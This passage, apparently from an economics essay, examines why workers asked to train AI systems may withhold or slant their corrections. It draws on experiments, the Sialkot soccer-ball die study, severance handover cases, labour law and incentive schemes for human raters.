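According to Gans and Landry, 91% of workers in the 2026 version of Cullen and colleagues' paper named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records about their work. This measures opportunity. Nearly all support workers could explain an exception by phone instead of in the chat, but that doesn't mean nearly all of them do. Cullen and colleagues have become more careful about this difference. In the 2025 abstract, they wrote that workers "rationally withhold expertise", but in the March 2026 abstract, that workers believe they have substantial flexibility in how much to withhold or share.

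### Refusing to sell data to an AI

The last three rows of the table concern survey-taking, which all the participants did for money. Some companies now sell AI systems that imitate survey respondents, so a participant who helped train one might later have fewer surveys to answer. Cullen and colleagues could therefore study a real conflict of interest, though most participants had only a side income at stake.

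Almost everyone in the 2025 experiment let the researchers train AI on their answers from that day, whichever video they had seen. The prices they asked for another survey varied so much that the $13 difference could be due to chance. Still, competition seems to matter a lot. If $13 was a 25% increase and $4 a 10% increase, people who had learned about the training asked for about $65, but only about $44 if the researchers also reminded them that someone else could do the survey. The reminder lowered the price by about $21, more than the $13 the video had added, which is a small example of the free-rider problem.

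The 2026 version has stronger evidence. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment with 971 people from Prolific, half of whom saw a video explaining that AI could learn from records of their behaviour, including their survey answers. Cullen and colleagues then offered everyone a $10 bonus for the right to use their past survey data. Of those who saw the video, 41% turned the money down, compared with 25% of the others. With about 485 people in each group, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The video group was also less willing to take part in future surveys at their usual rate.

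These people gave up real money, so the result reflects more than stated opinions. Some may have been protecting their privacy rather than their future income, because a video about AI and personal records could raise either concern. The two versions of the experiment used different questions, so the larger effect in 2026 isn't evidence that workers have become more guarded.

A refusal like this would matter much more to some developers than to others. When a developer can recruit from thousands of similar survey-takers, 59 of every 100 people who know what the data is for still accept. But if only two support workers know how the company treats bereaved customers, one refusal could remove half of what the system might learn about treating those customers.

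People in the experiment could also refuse openly, lose $10 and carry on. An employee whose manager requires every correction to go into the training data doesn't have that choice. Some of the people who would have refused might then cooperate fully, and others might quietly teach the system less. The experiment can't show how many would do each.

### Refusing to let an AI reuse finished work

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked people to share work that drew on their own expertise, which is closer to professional judgement than old survey answers are. They recruited professionals in management, sales, marketing and human resources, and gave each a realistic problem from their own field. A sales worker, for instance, had to respond to a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the worker could approve. Participants wrote down what they would do,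 explained their reasoning and answered questions from two simulated colleagues. An AI model then turned this material into about 15 short points of reusable knowledge, which participants could edit or remove.

Song and colleagues asked 31 participants to let other professionals reuse the material in a company repository, and 30 to let AI systems reuse it. Thirty people in the first group agreed, compared with 23 in the second. If it made no difference who would use the material, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance in about 2.6% of such experiments.

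With so few people, the result depends heavily on individual decisions. If one of the seven who refused the AI had agreed, the same statistical test would have given 5.3%, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. The size of the gap is also very uncertain, because the experiment is compatible with an agreement rate for AI anywhere from 59% to 88%.

A second decision by the same people makes the finding more convincing. The first was about an imagined company, so Song and colleagues also asked participants whether to add their material to an actual public repository. They told some participants that professionals would have access to it and others that AI systems would. Sharing with professionals was accepted by 28 of 31 people and sharing with AI by 18 of 30. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in 0.8% of such experiments. If three of the people who refused to share with AI had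 agreed, the result would have missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

In the second decision, people refused AI even when their answer had consequences. This doesn't independently confirm the first result, because the same people made both decisions, including any who were unusually suspicious of AI. The public setting also makes the second decision less like one in a workplace. Some people may be happy for their employer's system to learn from them but not for any AI in the world to do so. Publicity can't explain the whole gap, since the people sharing with professionals were also making their work public.

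The gap was especially wide for written reasoning, which the refund system most needs for hardship cases. In the AI group, 43% released their reasoning to the public repository, compared with 84% in the other group. For the answers themselves, the figures were 40% and 77%. Most of the gap came from people who refused to share anything, which a developer would notice. Among people who agreed to share something, there was no reliable difference in which parts they released to AI and to professionals.

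Participants decided whether to share their answers after writing them. During the tasks, most thought the study was about how professionals handle problems at work, so they had little reason to write vaguely to keep their skill from an AI. Song and colleagues therefore couldn't measure whether participants would have held back in this way. A support worker who knows from the start that every explanation will train the system can decide how much to include.

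Fear of replacement was only one of several concerns about sharing knowledge. Five of the 30 people in the AI group raised it in their written comments, as did one of the 31 in the human group. One participant worried about losing a job "because you have trained AI to replace your functions". In both groups, more people worried that someone would use their knowledge out of context, and several doubted that an AI could handle nuance or feelings. Those doubts are reasonable, and a worker who has them might refuse to share for the sake of customers and colleagues. Half the people in the human group mentioned helping others as a benefit of sharing, compared with about a quarter in the AI group.

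Song and colleagues also asked what would make people more willing to contribute. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, credit for later reuse scored 6.07 in the AI group and 4.97 in the human group. The ability to review, correct or withdraw a contribution scored 6.03 and 5.26. Protection against replacement raised willingness by similar amounts in both groups. Participants were predicting how they would respond to hypothetical promises, but their answers suggest that some people who refuse to teach AI would be willing to if they had a say in what happens to their knowledge afterwards.

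### Changing an answer to teach an AI

People can also agree to train an AI and then choose their answers to influence it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who only wanted money would accept an offer of $2 out of $10. Rejecting it costs the player $2, but it punishes the proposer and may teach them to be fairer.

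Treiman and colleagues had participants respond to offers from other people or from an AI, and told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across five experiments, these participants changed their behaviour to teach the AI to make fair offers. They gave up money to do so, even when they couldn't benefit from a fairer AI themselves.

This is the clearest evidence that people will change their behaviour when it is used to train an AI. A developer who treated the choices as a record of how people normally bargain would underestimate their willingness to accept low offers. The participants didn't need to be organised or to understand how the AI worked, and they were willing to pay for the chance to influence it.

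The participants weren't protecting their jobs, and their choices weren't necessarily false, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should accept $2. They may have thought that training the AI meant showing it how people ought to behave, which is often what a developer wants. On the refund team, the equivalent would be a worker who marks every generous answer as better. A worker who picks an answer they know is wrong, so that the system keeps needing help, has less justification. People who will give up a little money for fairness might still refuse to harm a customer to save their own job.

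Treiman and colleagues also invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to behave as they had during the training. If workers form a similar habit, their corrections could still be slanted even if a developer switches the training off for a week to get an honest baseline of how they handle drafts. Last year's chats avoid this problem, as do corrections from workers who have never taken part in the training.

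### Measuring the quality of the work

Cullen and colleagues varied whether people knew that records of their behaviour could train AI, Song and colleagues varied who would reuse the material, and Treiman and colleagues varied whether an AI would learn from the choices. None of these researchers scored corrections for accuracy or varied how much participants stood to lose. To measure the effect of having something to lose, a researcher would have to compare corrections from people whose jobs depend on the outcome with corrections from similar people whose jobs don't. Song and colleagues call for long-term studies, in real workplaces, of both the quality of what workers contribute and their willingness to share.

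In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the economist David Almog hired 450 US remote workers to sort images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. The workers weren't training an AI, but they could earn a contract extension if an evaluator gave them good feedback. When the evaluator could see how much a worker relied on the AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and performed measurably worse.

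The workers in Almog's study apparently cared how their use of AI looked. Ignoring good advice made their results worse, though they may not have realised it would. A similar concern could distort corrections even if no worker plans to sabotage the system. If managers can see how often each support worker accepts the AI's drafts unchanged, someone who accepts nearly all of them might look easy to replace, and so has a reason to rewrite good drafts. Each rewrite becomes a preference pair that marks the AI's acceptable draft as the worse answer, so the system learns to avoid replies that would have satisfied customers.

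## Terms of employment that give workers a reason to cooperate

A support worker who rewrites good drafts to look hard to replace is responding to the terms of the job, and the employer can change those terms. It can pay workers when training finishes, make severance depend on the handover, guarantee jobs, share later savings with workers, ask for their consent or negotiate with them as a group. Nobody seems to have compared how these terms affect corrections to an AI system. The best evidence that terms can change what workers tell their employer comes from soccer-ball factories in Pakistan.

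### The soccer-ball experiment

Factories in the city of Sialkot make about 30 million soccer balls a year. Most balls have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, invented and tested a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It reduced the cost of leather for pentagons by about 6.76% and total costs by about 1%, in an industry with profit margins of around 8%. The typical firm would save $413 a month and recover the cost of switching within 43 days.

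The new die saved leather, but it needed more careful placement, so cutters worked more slowly, at least while they were learning. More than 90% of firms paid purely by the piece, so unless the owner changed the rate, the firm would keep the savings and the cutter would earn less per hour.

In May 2012 Atkin and colleagues began giving the die and a 30-minute demonstration to 35 randomly selected firms. They gave another 18 firms $300, the value of the die, and 79 firms nothing. They expected firms to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread, but after 15 months only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it. One of the 79 firms that received nothing had bought 32 dies and also made more than 1,000 balls with them. It was unusual in paying its cutters a monthly salary and a performance bonus. When the researchers asked 18 of the firms with free dies why they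 weren't using them, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling.

The second experiment, in September 2013, tested whether pay was the problem. Of the firms in the first group, 31 were still in business. The researchers reminded all of them about the die and offered another demonstration. At 15 of the firms, they also explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings for each. (The new layout required small changes to the printing.) The researchers paid a third of the money at the start. To get the rest, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the new die competently, which for the cutter meant producing 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes. The other 16 firms received no offer of payment.

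Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted the die. In the next six months, five of those with the offer adopted the die, and none of those without it did. One firm without the offer adopted the die in the following six months. After adjusting for the kinds of firm in each group, Atkin and colleagues estimate that the offer increased adoption by 32 percentage points at first and 27 about a year later. The experiment was small, but none of the almost 26 million possible ways to divide the firms between the groups would have produced a larger short-run effect.

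The researchers' field notes record that one cutter told them privately that the new die gave him 10 to 12 extra pentagons a sheet. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter said "only 2 to 4". The owner then watched him cut 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes, and the firm adopted the die. At another firm, a cutter turned down the money because the owner wouldn't pay him for the extra panels afterwards.

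These stories don't show how many cutters misled their employers, and Atkin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe everything workers and owners told each other. But their surveys suggest that owners listened to cutters. All three owners whose head cutter recommended the die adopted it, while four of the six whose head cutter advised against it did not. Cutters also didn't dislike new tools in general. In 1994 firms started using an earlier die that made cutting faster, and 23 of 24 owners remembered no resistance to it.

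Another possible explanation is that the money made the new die cheaper to try. The researchers offered $320, including $50 for the firm's expenses, and calculated that a subsidy of that size would have increased adoption by at most 10 percentage points, unless owners had been almost certain that the die didn't work.

### From a cutting tool to an AI system

The cutters weren't protecting their jobs. The new die required slightly more labour, so it might have increased the demand for cutters. A month's earnings was enough to cover most workers' losses while they learned to use it. A support worker who expects an AI system to replace them has more to lose. In the earlier example, the job was worth $8,000 to the worker, or about two months' pay, and it could be worth far more to someone with no similar employer nearby.

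A cutter also had only one fact to reveal, and the owner could check it by counting pentagons for three minutes. A manager can't check that quickly whether a worker has explained every unwritten practice about hardship. So the experiment is better evidence that pay can stop workers from misreporting something checkable than that it can draw out tacit knowledge. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, gave the experiment's more general lesson in a Columbia Business School article: an employer who wants truthful information about a new technology may have to let workers share in its benefits.

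The payment in Sialkot resembled the completion bonus in Gans and Landry's model, but the workers had less reason to doubt that they would get it. Outsiders had promised the money, paid part of it in advance and set a clear test. A company could give the refund team similar assurance by depositing the bonus with a third party and agreeing on a test, such as how well the system handles 200 past hardship cases. The workers could still lose the bonus if the engineers built a poor system from good corrections. Paying everyone on a fixed date would remove that risk but would reward workers for staying rather than for teaching the system.

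### Severance in exchange for training a replacement

Employers have often used severance pay to get a handover from people they are about to dismiss. In 2014 the electricity company Southern California Edison began transferring most of its computer work to outside contractors. *Southern California Edison IT workers 'beyond furious' over H-1B replacements* (Thibodeau, 2015) quotes the company's estimate of about 400 layoffs and another 100 or so voluntary departures. The contractors brought in staff from India on H-1B visas, which are temporary visas for skilled foreign workers, and Edison's employees had to train them. Hira (2015), a public policy researcher, told the US Senate that employees who refused would be fired for misconduct and lose both their severance and their eligibility for unemployment insurance. He estimated that each replacement cost about $40,000 a year less than the employee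 they replaced.

Disney replaced about 250 technology workers in Florida in the same way. Leo Perrero, an engineer, testified that he had just had an excellent performance review when an executive told him and about two dozen colleagues that their jobs would end in 90 days (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Impact of High-Skilled Immigration on U.S. Workers*, 2016). They would get no severance if they didn't cooperate. Disney also offered a "stay bonus", but accounts of its size differ. *The Walt Disney Company* (O'Rourke, 2016), a business-school case study, reports 10% of annual salary. A New York Times report republished by Transmosis gives 10% of severance pay, which would be less for anyone whose severance was below a year's salary.

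Severance on these terms makes open refusal very expensive. It does much less to deter a worker who attends every session but leaves out the difficult cases, because the employer can withhold the money only if it notices. Disney's schedule gave it some chance of noticing. One worker described 30 days recording his work, 30 days working beside his replacement, and 30 days checking the results while the replacement did the whole job. That last month would have exposed many omissions while he was still there to fill them. A developer could copy this by letting the AI system answer customers for a month under the team's supervision, though a rare case might not come up in that time.

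None of these accounts measures how well the workers taught. The replacements were also people, who could ask questions when an explanation made no sense. Workers who had left something out would have had little reason to admit it, and some had signed agreements not to speak. At the same hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the Connecticut company Northeast Utilities had required workers to stay silent to receive severance. One of its workers told another senator's staff that they could protest only by putting small American flags outside their cubicles, which disappeared as people left.

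These terms can also damage the employer's reputation. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Disney Reverses 35 Layoffs, but No Fairytale Ending for Thousands of Others*, Disney cancelled a plan to replace 35 technology workers at its television network ABC after the publicity about Florida, though this did not help the 250 who had already gone.

### Job guarantees and shared savings

A job guarantee reduces what a worker stands to lose instead of only compensating for the loss, as severance does. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Ohio, has guaranteed work since 1958 to employees with enough years of service. The guarantee covers at least 30 hours a week, but not the same job or rate of pay. The company also promises not to cut a piece rate merely because someone earns a lot from it. Each worker's annual bonus depends partly on how supervisors rate the worker's ideas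 and cooperation. When sales collapsed in the early 1980s, Lincoln retrained about fifty factory workers as salespeople instead of laying them off.

NUMMI, a California car factory run jointly by General Motors and Toyota, went further in asking workers for their knowledge. Its agreement with the United Auto Workers ruled out layoffs unless severe economic conditions threatened the company's survival, and even then NUMMI had to cut managers' pay first. Paul Adler's *Time-and-Motion Regained* (1993) describes how workers there timed each other with stopwatches, compared methods and wrote the standard procedure themselves. The moulders at Watertown had gone on strike over stopwatches. When sales fell in the late 1980s, NUMMI moved surplus workers to training and improvement projects, as the agreement implied it would.

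Neither company shows the effect of a job guarantee alone. NUMMI also had careful hiring, a new style of management and a workforce made up mostly of people who had lost their jobs when General Motors closed the same factory in 1982. Lincoln combined its guarantee with large bonuses. Both cases show that workers will help write down and improve their own methods under terms that protect them from losing their jobs as a result. NUMMI also shows the limits of such a promise, because it closed in 2010 after General Motors pulled out.

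For the refund team, a guarantee might cost less than it seems. Suppose the company eventually needs six people instead of 20. If 60% of the staff left every year, as in the estimate for contact centres mentioned earlier, the team would shrink to six in about 16 months without layoffs. The reduction would probably take longer because fewer people would leave guaranteed jobs. The company would also have to protect their pay, because a guaranteed job at a much lower wage would leave workers with the motive for withholding that Cullen and colleagues describe.

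The company could instead give workers a share of what the system saves. If the 14 jobs cost $4,080 a month each, the system would save about $57,000 a month. A tenth of that, divided equally among the original 20 workers, would give each about $286 a month, or nearly $6,900 over two years. Those who had left would need to receive it too, since they would have lost the most.

This would give the team a reason to want the system to work, but it would hardly reward any one person for a careful explanation. A worker whose corrections increased the savings by 1% would earn less than $3 extra a month. The company also calculates the savings and could attribute them to something other than the AI. A fixed sum for each year the system stays in use would be easier to verify.

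### Consent and collective agreements

Song and colleagues found that people expected they would contribute more if they could review or withdraw their contributions. A right to withdraw gives workers some power after they have taught the system, when they would otherwise have the least. It also helps the developer, because workers who can refuse openly have less need to pretend to cooperate.

A right to withdraw corrections protects workers much less once a company has trained a model on them. European data protection law lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, also doubts that employees can usually give free consent, because they may fear the consequences of refusing. A more honest company could promise to keep each worker's corrections separate,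 retrain the model every three months and leave out anything withdrawn before each retraining. It would have to admit that earlier versions, and any systems trained on their outputs, might keep the skill learned from the withdrawn corrections.

Even a withdrawal that works may not protect the worker's wage if 19 colleagues have taught the AI the same thing. Cullen and colleagues' model therefore favours collective bargaining, and unions have started to negotiate about AI. The 2023 film and television agreement of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA requires producers to get an actor's consent before creating a digital replica of them and to describe how they intend to use it. If producers make the replica for a film the actor is working on, they must pay the actor for the days they would otherwise have worked. In the same year, hotel workers in Las Vegas negotiated severance of $2,000 for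 each year of service if technology eliminates their job.

These agreements are evidence that groups can get such terms, but not that the terms produce better training data. Film writers found AI training harder to settle, and their 2023 agreement only reserves the union's right to argue that studios may not train AI on writers' work. A union may also represent some raters better than others. Senior staff might accept a deal that guarantees six jobs by length of service, which would give newer colleagues little reason to cooperate. Outside contractors usually have no vote.

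### Whether the wage already pays for the teaching

Employers have a straightforward case for asking workers to train AI without extra pay, since they already pay for the workers' time and may decide how to use it. Employees have always trained colleagues, written manuals and explained exceptions, and their duty of loyalty forbids them to work against the employer's interests. Employers also usually own what employees produce. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), when the question of who would own an academic's "digital twin" came up at a book-fair panel, Lisa Hinchliffe of the University of Illinois considered it already settled. Under its rules, her university owns all intellectual property that employees develop in their work, except traditional academic works such as course notes.

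The labour lawyer De Stefano, in *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training*, argues that training a replacement is a separate job. The worker is paid to answer customers, but the same hour also produces material for a system that may take over the work. The employer gets two products and pays for one, which De Stefano calls "a hidden double shift". He accepts that employers have always learned from their workers. But a person who trains a colleague knows they are doing it, whereas software can record thousands of decisions without the worker's knowledge or any say in their use. He wants the law to recognise such compulsory training as a substantial change to the job, and employers to pay for it and bargain over it in advance.

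An employer could reply that recording takes no extra time from the worker. De Stefano says that neither the working day nor the wage increases, so "theft" is a strong word for recordings of work that people would have done anyway. The word fits better when corrections take extra effort. The Airbnb workers annotated about 11 cases a day on top of their usual work. At two minutes each, that would take 22 minutes, or nearly 5% of an eight-hour shift. If managers still expected them to serve the same number of customers, the extra work would be unpaid. De Stefano also cites an academic editor whose fee fell after she started correcting an AI system's work, although she said this could take longer than editing from scratch.

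The ownership argument is also incomplete. An employer can own the chat in which a worker granted a refund, but employees normally keep their general skill and experience and may use them in their next job. An AI system trained on the chats can reproduce some of that skill. In *When workers become 'skills'*, Qian and Yu (2026) point out that data protection law covers personal data and intellectual property law covers authored works, but tacit knowledge fits neither category well. They argue that selling labour doesn't mean handing over personal judgement.

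An employer's appeal to the contract is stronger if both sides knew, when they agreed the wage, that the job included training an AI system. A worker who knew this could have asked for more money, as Gans and Landry assume, but an employee of fifteen years never had that chance. Neither worker is justified in marking wrong refusals as better, because this would hurt customers, who had no part in the dispute.

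### What the law protects

In the United States, Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together "for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". Employees don't need a union to be protected, so a petition like the one at Meta can qualify. The Act doesn't protect independent contractors, who include many of the people who grade AI answers by the hour.

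The act doesn't protect workers who quietly hold back. In *Elk Lumber Company* (1950), the National Labor Relations Board considered workers who loaded timber onto railway wagons. Their employer had replaced piece rates with a lower hourly wage, so they slowed down to a pace they thought the new wage deserved. The Board ruled that the employer could dismiss them. Workers who deliberately gave false corrections would be even less likely to be protected.

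Workers who stay on the job but openly refuse one part of it also usually lack legal protection. The law would generally protect the refund team if they went on strike, but the company could probably discipline them if they kept answering customers and refused only to explain their exceptions. That gives workers a reason to refuse in secret, which is worse for the developer. An employer can avoid this by promising not to punish anyone who openly declines.

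European workers often have a say before their employer introduces a system. In Germany, an elected works council must agree to technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and an arbitration panel settles the matter if the two sides can't agree. A log of who made each correction would probably count as such technology. In 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a works council's objection to ChatGPT, but the staff in that case used private accounts that the employer couldn't access. If a larger German employer plans substantial job cuts, the council can also demand a plan to compensate those affected, though it can't forbid the automation. In France, a court in Nanterre ordered a company in 2025 to suspend new AI tools because it had started using them before it finished consulting its works council.

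Chinese courts have considered what happens to workers after AI takes over their jobs. eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the Hangzhou dismissal mentioned earlier. The worker, a quality assurance supervisor surnamed Zhou, matched customers' questions with AI models and filtered out illegal or private content. When AI models took over this work, his employer offered him a lower position and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. He refused, and the company dismissed him, offering him 311,695 yuan, about a year's salary.

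Chinese law allows an employer to end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances". The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that this usually means something like a merger or relocation, and that replacing a worker with AI didn't qualify. It also found that the company's offer of a new position was unreasonable because of the pay cut. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the court as saying the company had not shown "business downsizing or operational difficulties". Fortune (2026) reports a separate statement by the court that companies can't unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

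The ruling concerns dismissal and doesn't decide whether Zhou's employer could train AI on his work or owed him anything for it. It still affects a rater's incentive to cooperate, because a worker with a right to a comparable job or more compensation has less to fear from teaching the AI well. An arbitration panel in Beijing had reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about a man who collected map data, because it found that his employer had chosen to adopt AI and couldn't pass the risk on to him.

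How much this reassures workers depends on the size of the award and their chance of getting it. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a graphic designer in Guangzhou who had received 41,000 yuan in severance and won another 35,000, or about $5,200. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, doubts that the state has the capacity or interest to enforce its employment laws rigorously. He also points out that Zhou is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old to hire.

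## Paying for accurate corrections when the answer is unknown

Even a support worker with a guaranteed job might rush through corrections at the end of a shift. A developer can offer more money for accurate work, but it doesn't know the right answer in many hardship cases, so it can't tell who has earned the money. Economists and computer scientists have designed payments for this situation, which work much better against carelessness than against a motive to mislead.

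### Bonuses for raters with nothing at stake

Most of the early experiments on raters' pay used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) varied how much they paid people to put photographs in order and solve word puzzles. Higher pay increased the amount of work people did but not its quality. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than people paid less. The form of payment mattered more, since paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent rate per piece.

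*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 ways to motivate people, from appeals to do the right thing to fines for wrong answers. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers with no special incentive averaged 2.08 correct answers, and the two best schemes each raised that by almost half an answer. One fined workers who disagreed with other workers, and the other rewarded answers that proved more common than people had predicted. Appeals and other social incentives had no measurable effect.

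*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) helped to explain why such results varied. Ho, Suri and colleagues asked 1,000 people to proofread an article containing 20 planted spelling mistakes. Everyone earned 50 cents, and some could earn another dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. People offered this bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than people offered none. Guaranteeing the extra dollar worked about as well, but it cost $1.50 a person instead of 97 cents. In a follow-up, a five-cent bonus had little or no effect. Most of Shaw and colleagues' bonuses may have achieved so little because they were only three cents.

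Bonuses made no clear difference when people transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech. People who spent longer on those tasks did no better, and Ho and colleagues concluded that a bonus helps only where more effort produces better work. A bonus might therefore get a support worker to read a whole discharge letter, but it won't help a new recruit who doesn't know how the company treats bereaved customers.

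Paying for accuracy is harder with preference pairs, because two careful people may prefer different replies. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, based a bonus on test cases with established right answers, mixed in with ordinary work. They asked 90 people to pick the safer of two AI replies in nine cases, two of which were tests. Getting both tests right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the tests looked just like the other cases. In that group, people who passed were 92.2% accurate on the remaining seven cases, compared with 81.1% for people who failed. The tests identified careful raters, but the experiment can't show that the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone had the chance to earn it.

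A developer who doesn't know the right answers can also check whether each rater gives the same answer when shown the same item twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses bonuses based on such checks. In the paper's model, quadrupling the number of checks cuts the shortfall from the ideal result to a quarter if the bonus is proportional to the consistency score, but only to a little under half if it is all-or-nothing. The model assumes, however, that bad raters are careless and sometimes label at random. A support worker who always marks the refusal as better is perfectly consistent and would collect the full bonus.

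Inconsistent raters aren't always a source of random error. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent raters in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who pays for consistency could therefore change the verdict without making anyone more careful.

Careful checking also gets more expensive as AI drafts improve. Suppose a support worker values the effort of checking a draft properly at 20 cents, and the company pays for each reply that turns out to be right. If one draft in ten is wrong, the worker gains from checking only in that one case, so the company has to pay at least $2 a reply. If one in a hundred is wrong, it has to pay $20. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the cost grows without limit under any payment that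 depends only on accuracy, including payment for agreeing with other raters. They propose planting errors in some drafts and paying a bonus for correcting them. With an error planted in one draft in twenty, a $4 bonus earns the worker an average of 20 cents for each draft checked, however good the AI becomes.

### How much an interested rater can credibly report

These payments compensate raters for the effort of doing the job well. A rater with a conflict of interest has another reason to report falsely, and a developer who knows this will discount the rater's reports. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information can still get through when the listener can't check it.

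Suppose a support worker scores each type of case from 0 to 1 on how much it needs a person, and the company staffs its team accordingly. Every true score is equally likely. The worker wants the staffing the company would choose if each true score were 0.05 higher. If the company believed the scores, the worker would report 0.55 for a case that deserved 0.50. The company would learn to subtract 0.05, the worker would then add 0.10, and soon the company could learn nothing from the exact numbers.

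Broad categories can survive because a worker who exaggerates has to jump a long way. In this example, the worker can credibly convey only three levels:

| Report | True scores it covers | Score the company acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

If the true score is 0.40, the worker would like the company to act on 0.45. Reporting "medium" leads it to act on 0.30 and reporting "high" on 0.73, so "medium" is closer and the worker reports honestly. At each boundary, the worker is indifferent between the categories on either side. In general, if the worker wants scores shifted by b, the number of levels is the largest whole number N for which

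2 × N × (N − 1) × b < 1

With a shift b of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three levels and 1.2 for four, so at most three levels are possible. A shift of 0.01 would allow up to seven. With a shift of 0.25 or more, there is only one level, and the company learns nothing.

Reports can convey at most three levels, and there is always another equilibrium in which the company ignores every report. But the model assumes that lying has no direct downside for the worker, and a worker who dislikes lying could convey more. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. In those models, a listener can often treat silence as bad news if they know the other person has something to report. A company can't do this with an unwritten practice it has never heard of, because it won't notice that nobody has mentioned it.

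### Paying raters by comparing their reports

Peer prediction changes the worker's incentives by making pay depend on other raters' reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, introduced the method, which would work like this for the refund team:

1. The company estimates how workers' opinions go together. Suppose that when one worker favours an exception, a colleague does too 80% of the time. When the first worker favours refusal, the colleague favours an exception 30% of the time.
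2. A worker reads a case and reports "exception" or "refusal".
3. The company turns the report into a forecast. "Exception" becomes an 80% chance that a colleague will also report "exception", and "refusal" becomes a 30% chance.
4. It pays the worker according to how good the forecast was, using a formula that pays best on average when the forecast matches what the worker really expects.

One such formula pays 1 minus the square of the forecast's error. If the colleague is honest, a worker who favours the exception expects 0.84 units for reporting it and 0.59 for reporting "refusal", so the worker earns more by being honest too. The company never needs to know the right answer. But if everyone reports "exception" without reading the case, each gets 0.96 units, more than they would earn by being honest.

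Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks each person to give an answer and predict how many others will give each answer. The company doesn't have to estimate how people's opinions are correlated. An answer earns more if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. People who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than other people do, so they should expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, researchers asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented, and people whose pay depended on the serum claimed to recognise fewer of those.

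Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, developed a rule that uses several items from each rater. It pays for agreement on an item that two raters share, minus their agreement on unrelated items. Suppose that "exception" and "refusal" are each right half the time, and that two raters each recognise the right answer 85% of the time, with independent errors. If both are honest, they agree on a shared item when both are right or both are wrong:

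0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745

On unrelated items they agree half the time by chance, so each expects 0.745 − 0.5 = 0.245 units an item. Other strategies give different results:

| What the two raters do | Agreement on shared items | Agreement on unrelated items | Units each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 74.5% | 50% | 0.245 |
| One reverses every label | 25.5% | 50% | −0.245 |
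| Both reverse every label | 74.5% | 50% | 0.245 |
| Both always report "exception" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both go by the length of the customer's message | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

Subtracting the unrelated agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, and a rater who reverses labels while the other is honest loses money. But two raters who both reverse their labels earn as much as two honest ones. They could earn twice as much if both reported "exception" for the longer half of the messages and "refusal" for the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that shortcuts like this can make peer prediction worse than checking some answers, where the developer can check them.

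*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts the rule to preference pairs. Suppose a worker prefers reply A to reply B. A colleague who compares a third reply, C, with B will probably choose C, because B seems weak. Another colleague who compares C with A is less likely to choose C. The worker earns money if the first colleague chooses C and loses money if the second does. Chen and colleagues prove that when all raters use the same strategy, no stable strategy pays more than honesty, although if all raters reverse every label, they earn the same. No payment rule can make honesty pay more than this reversal unless the developer knows something about how often each answer should occur.

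### The payment needed to outweigh a stake

Suppose each false label is worth 10 cents to a worker because it helps to delay the system. Under the agreement rule, an honest label earns 0.49 units more than a reversed one if the colleague is honest. The company therefore has to make each unit worth more than

$0.10 / 0.49 = about $0.20

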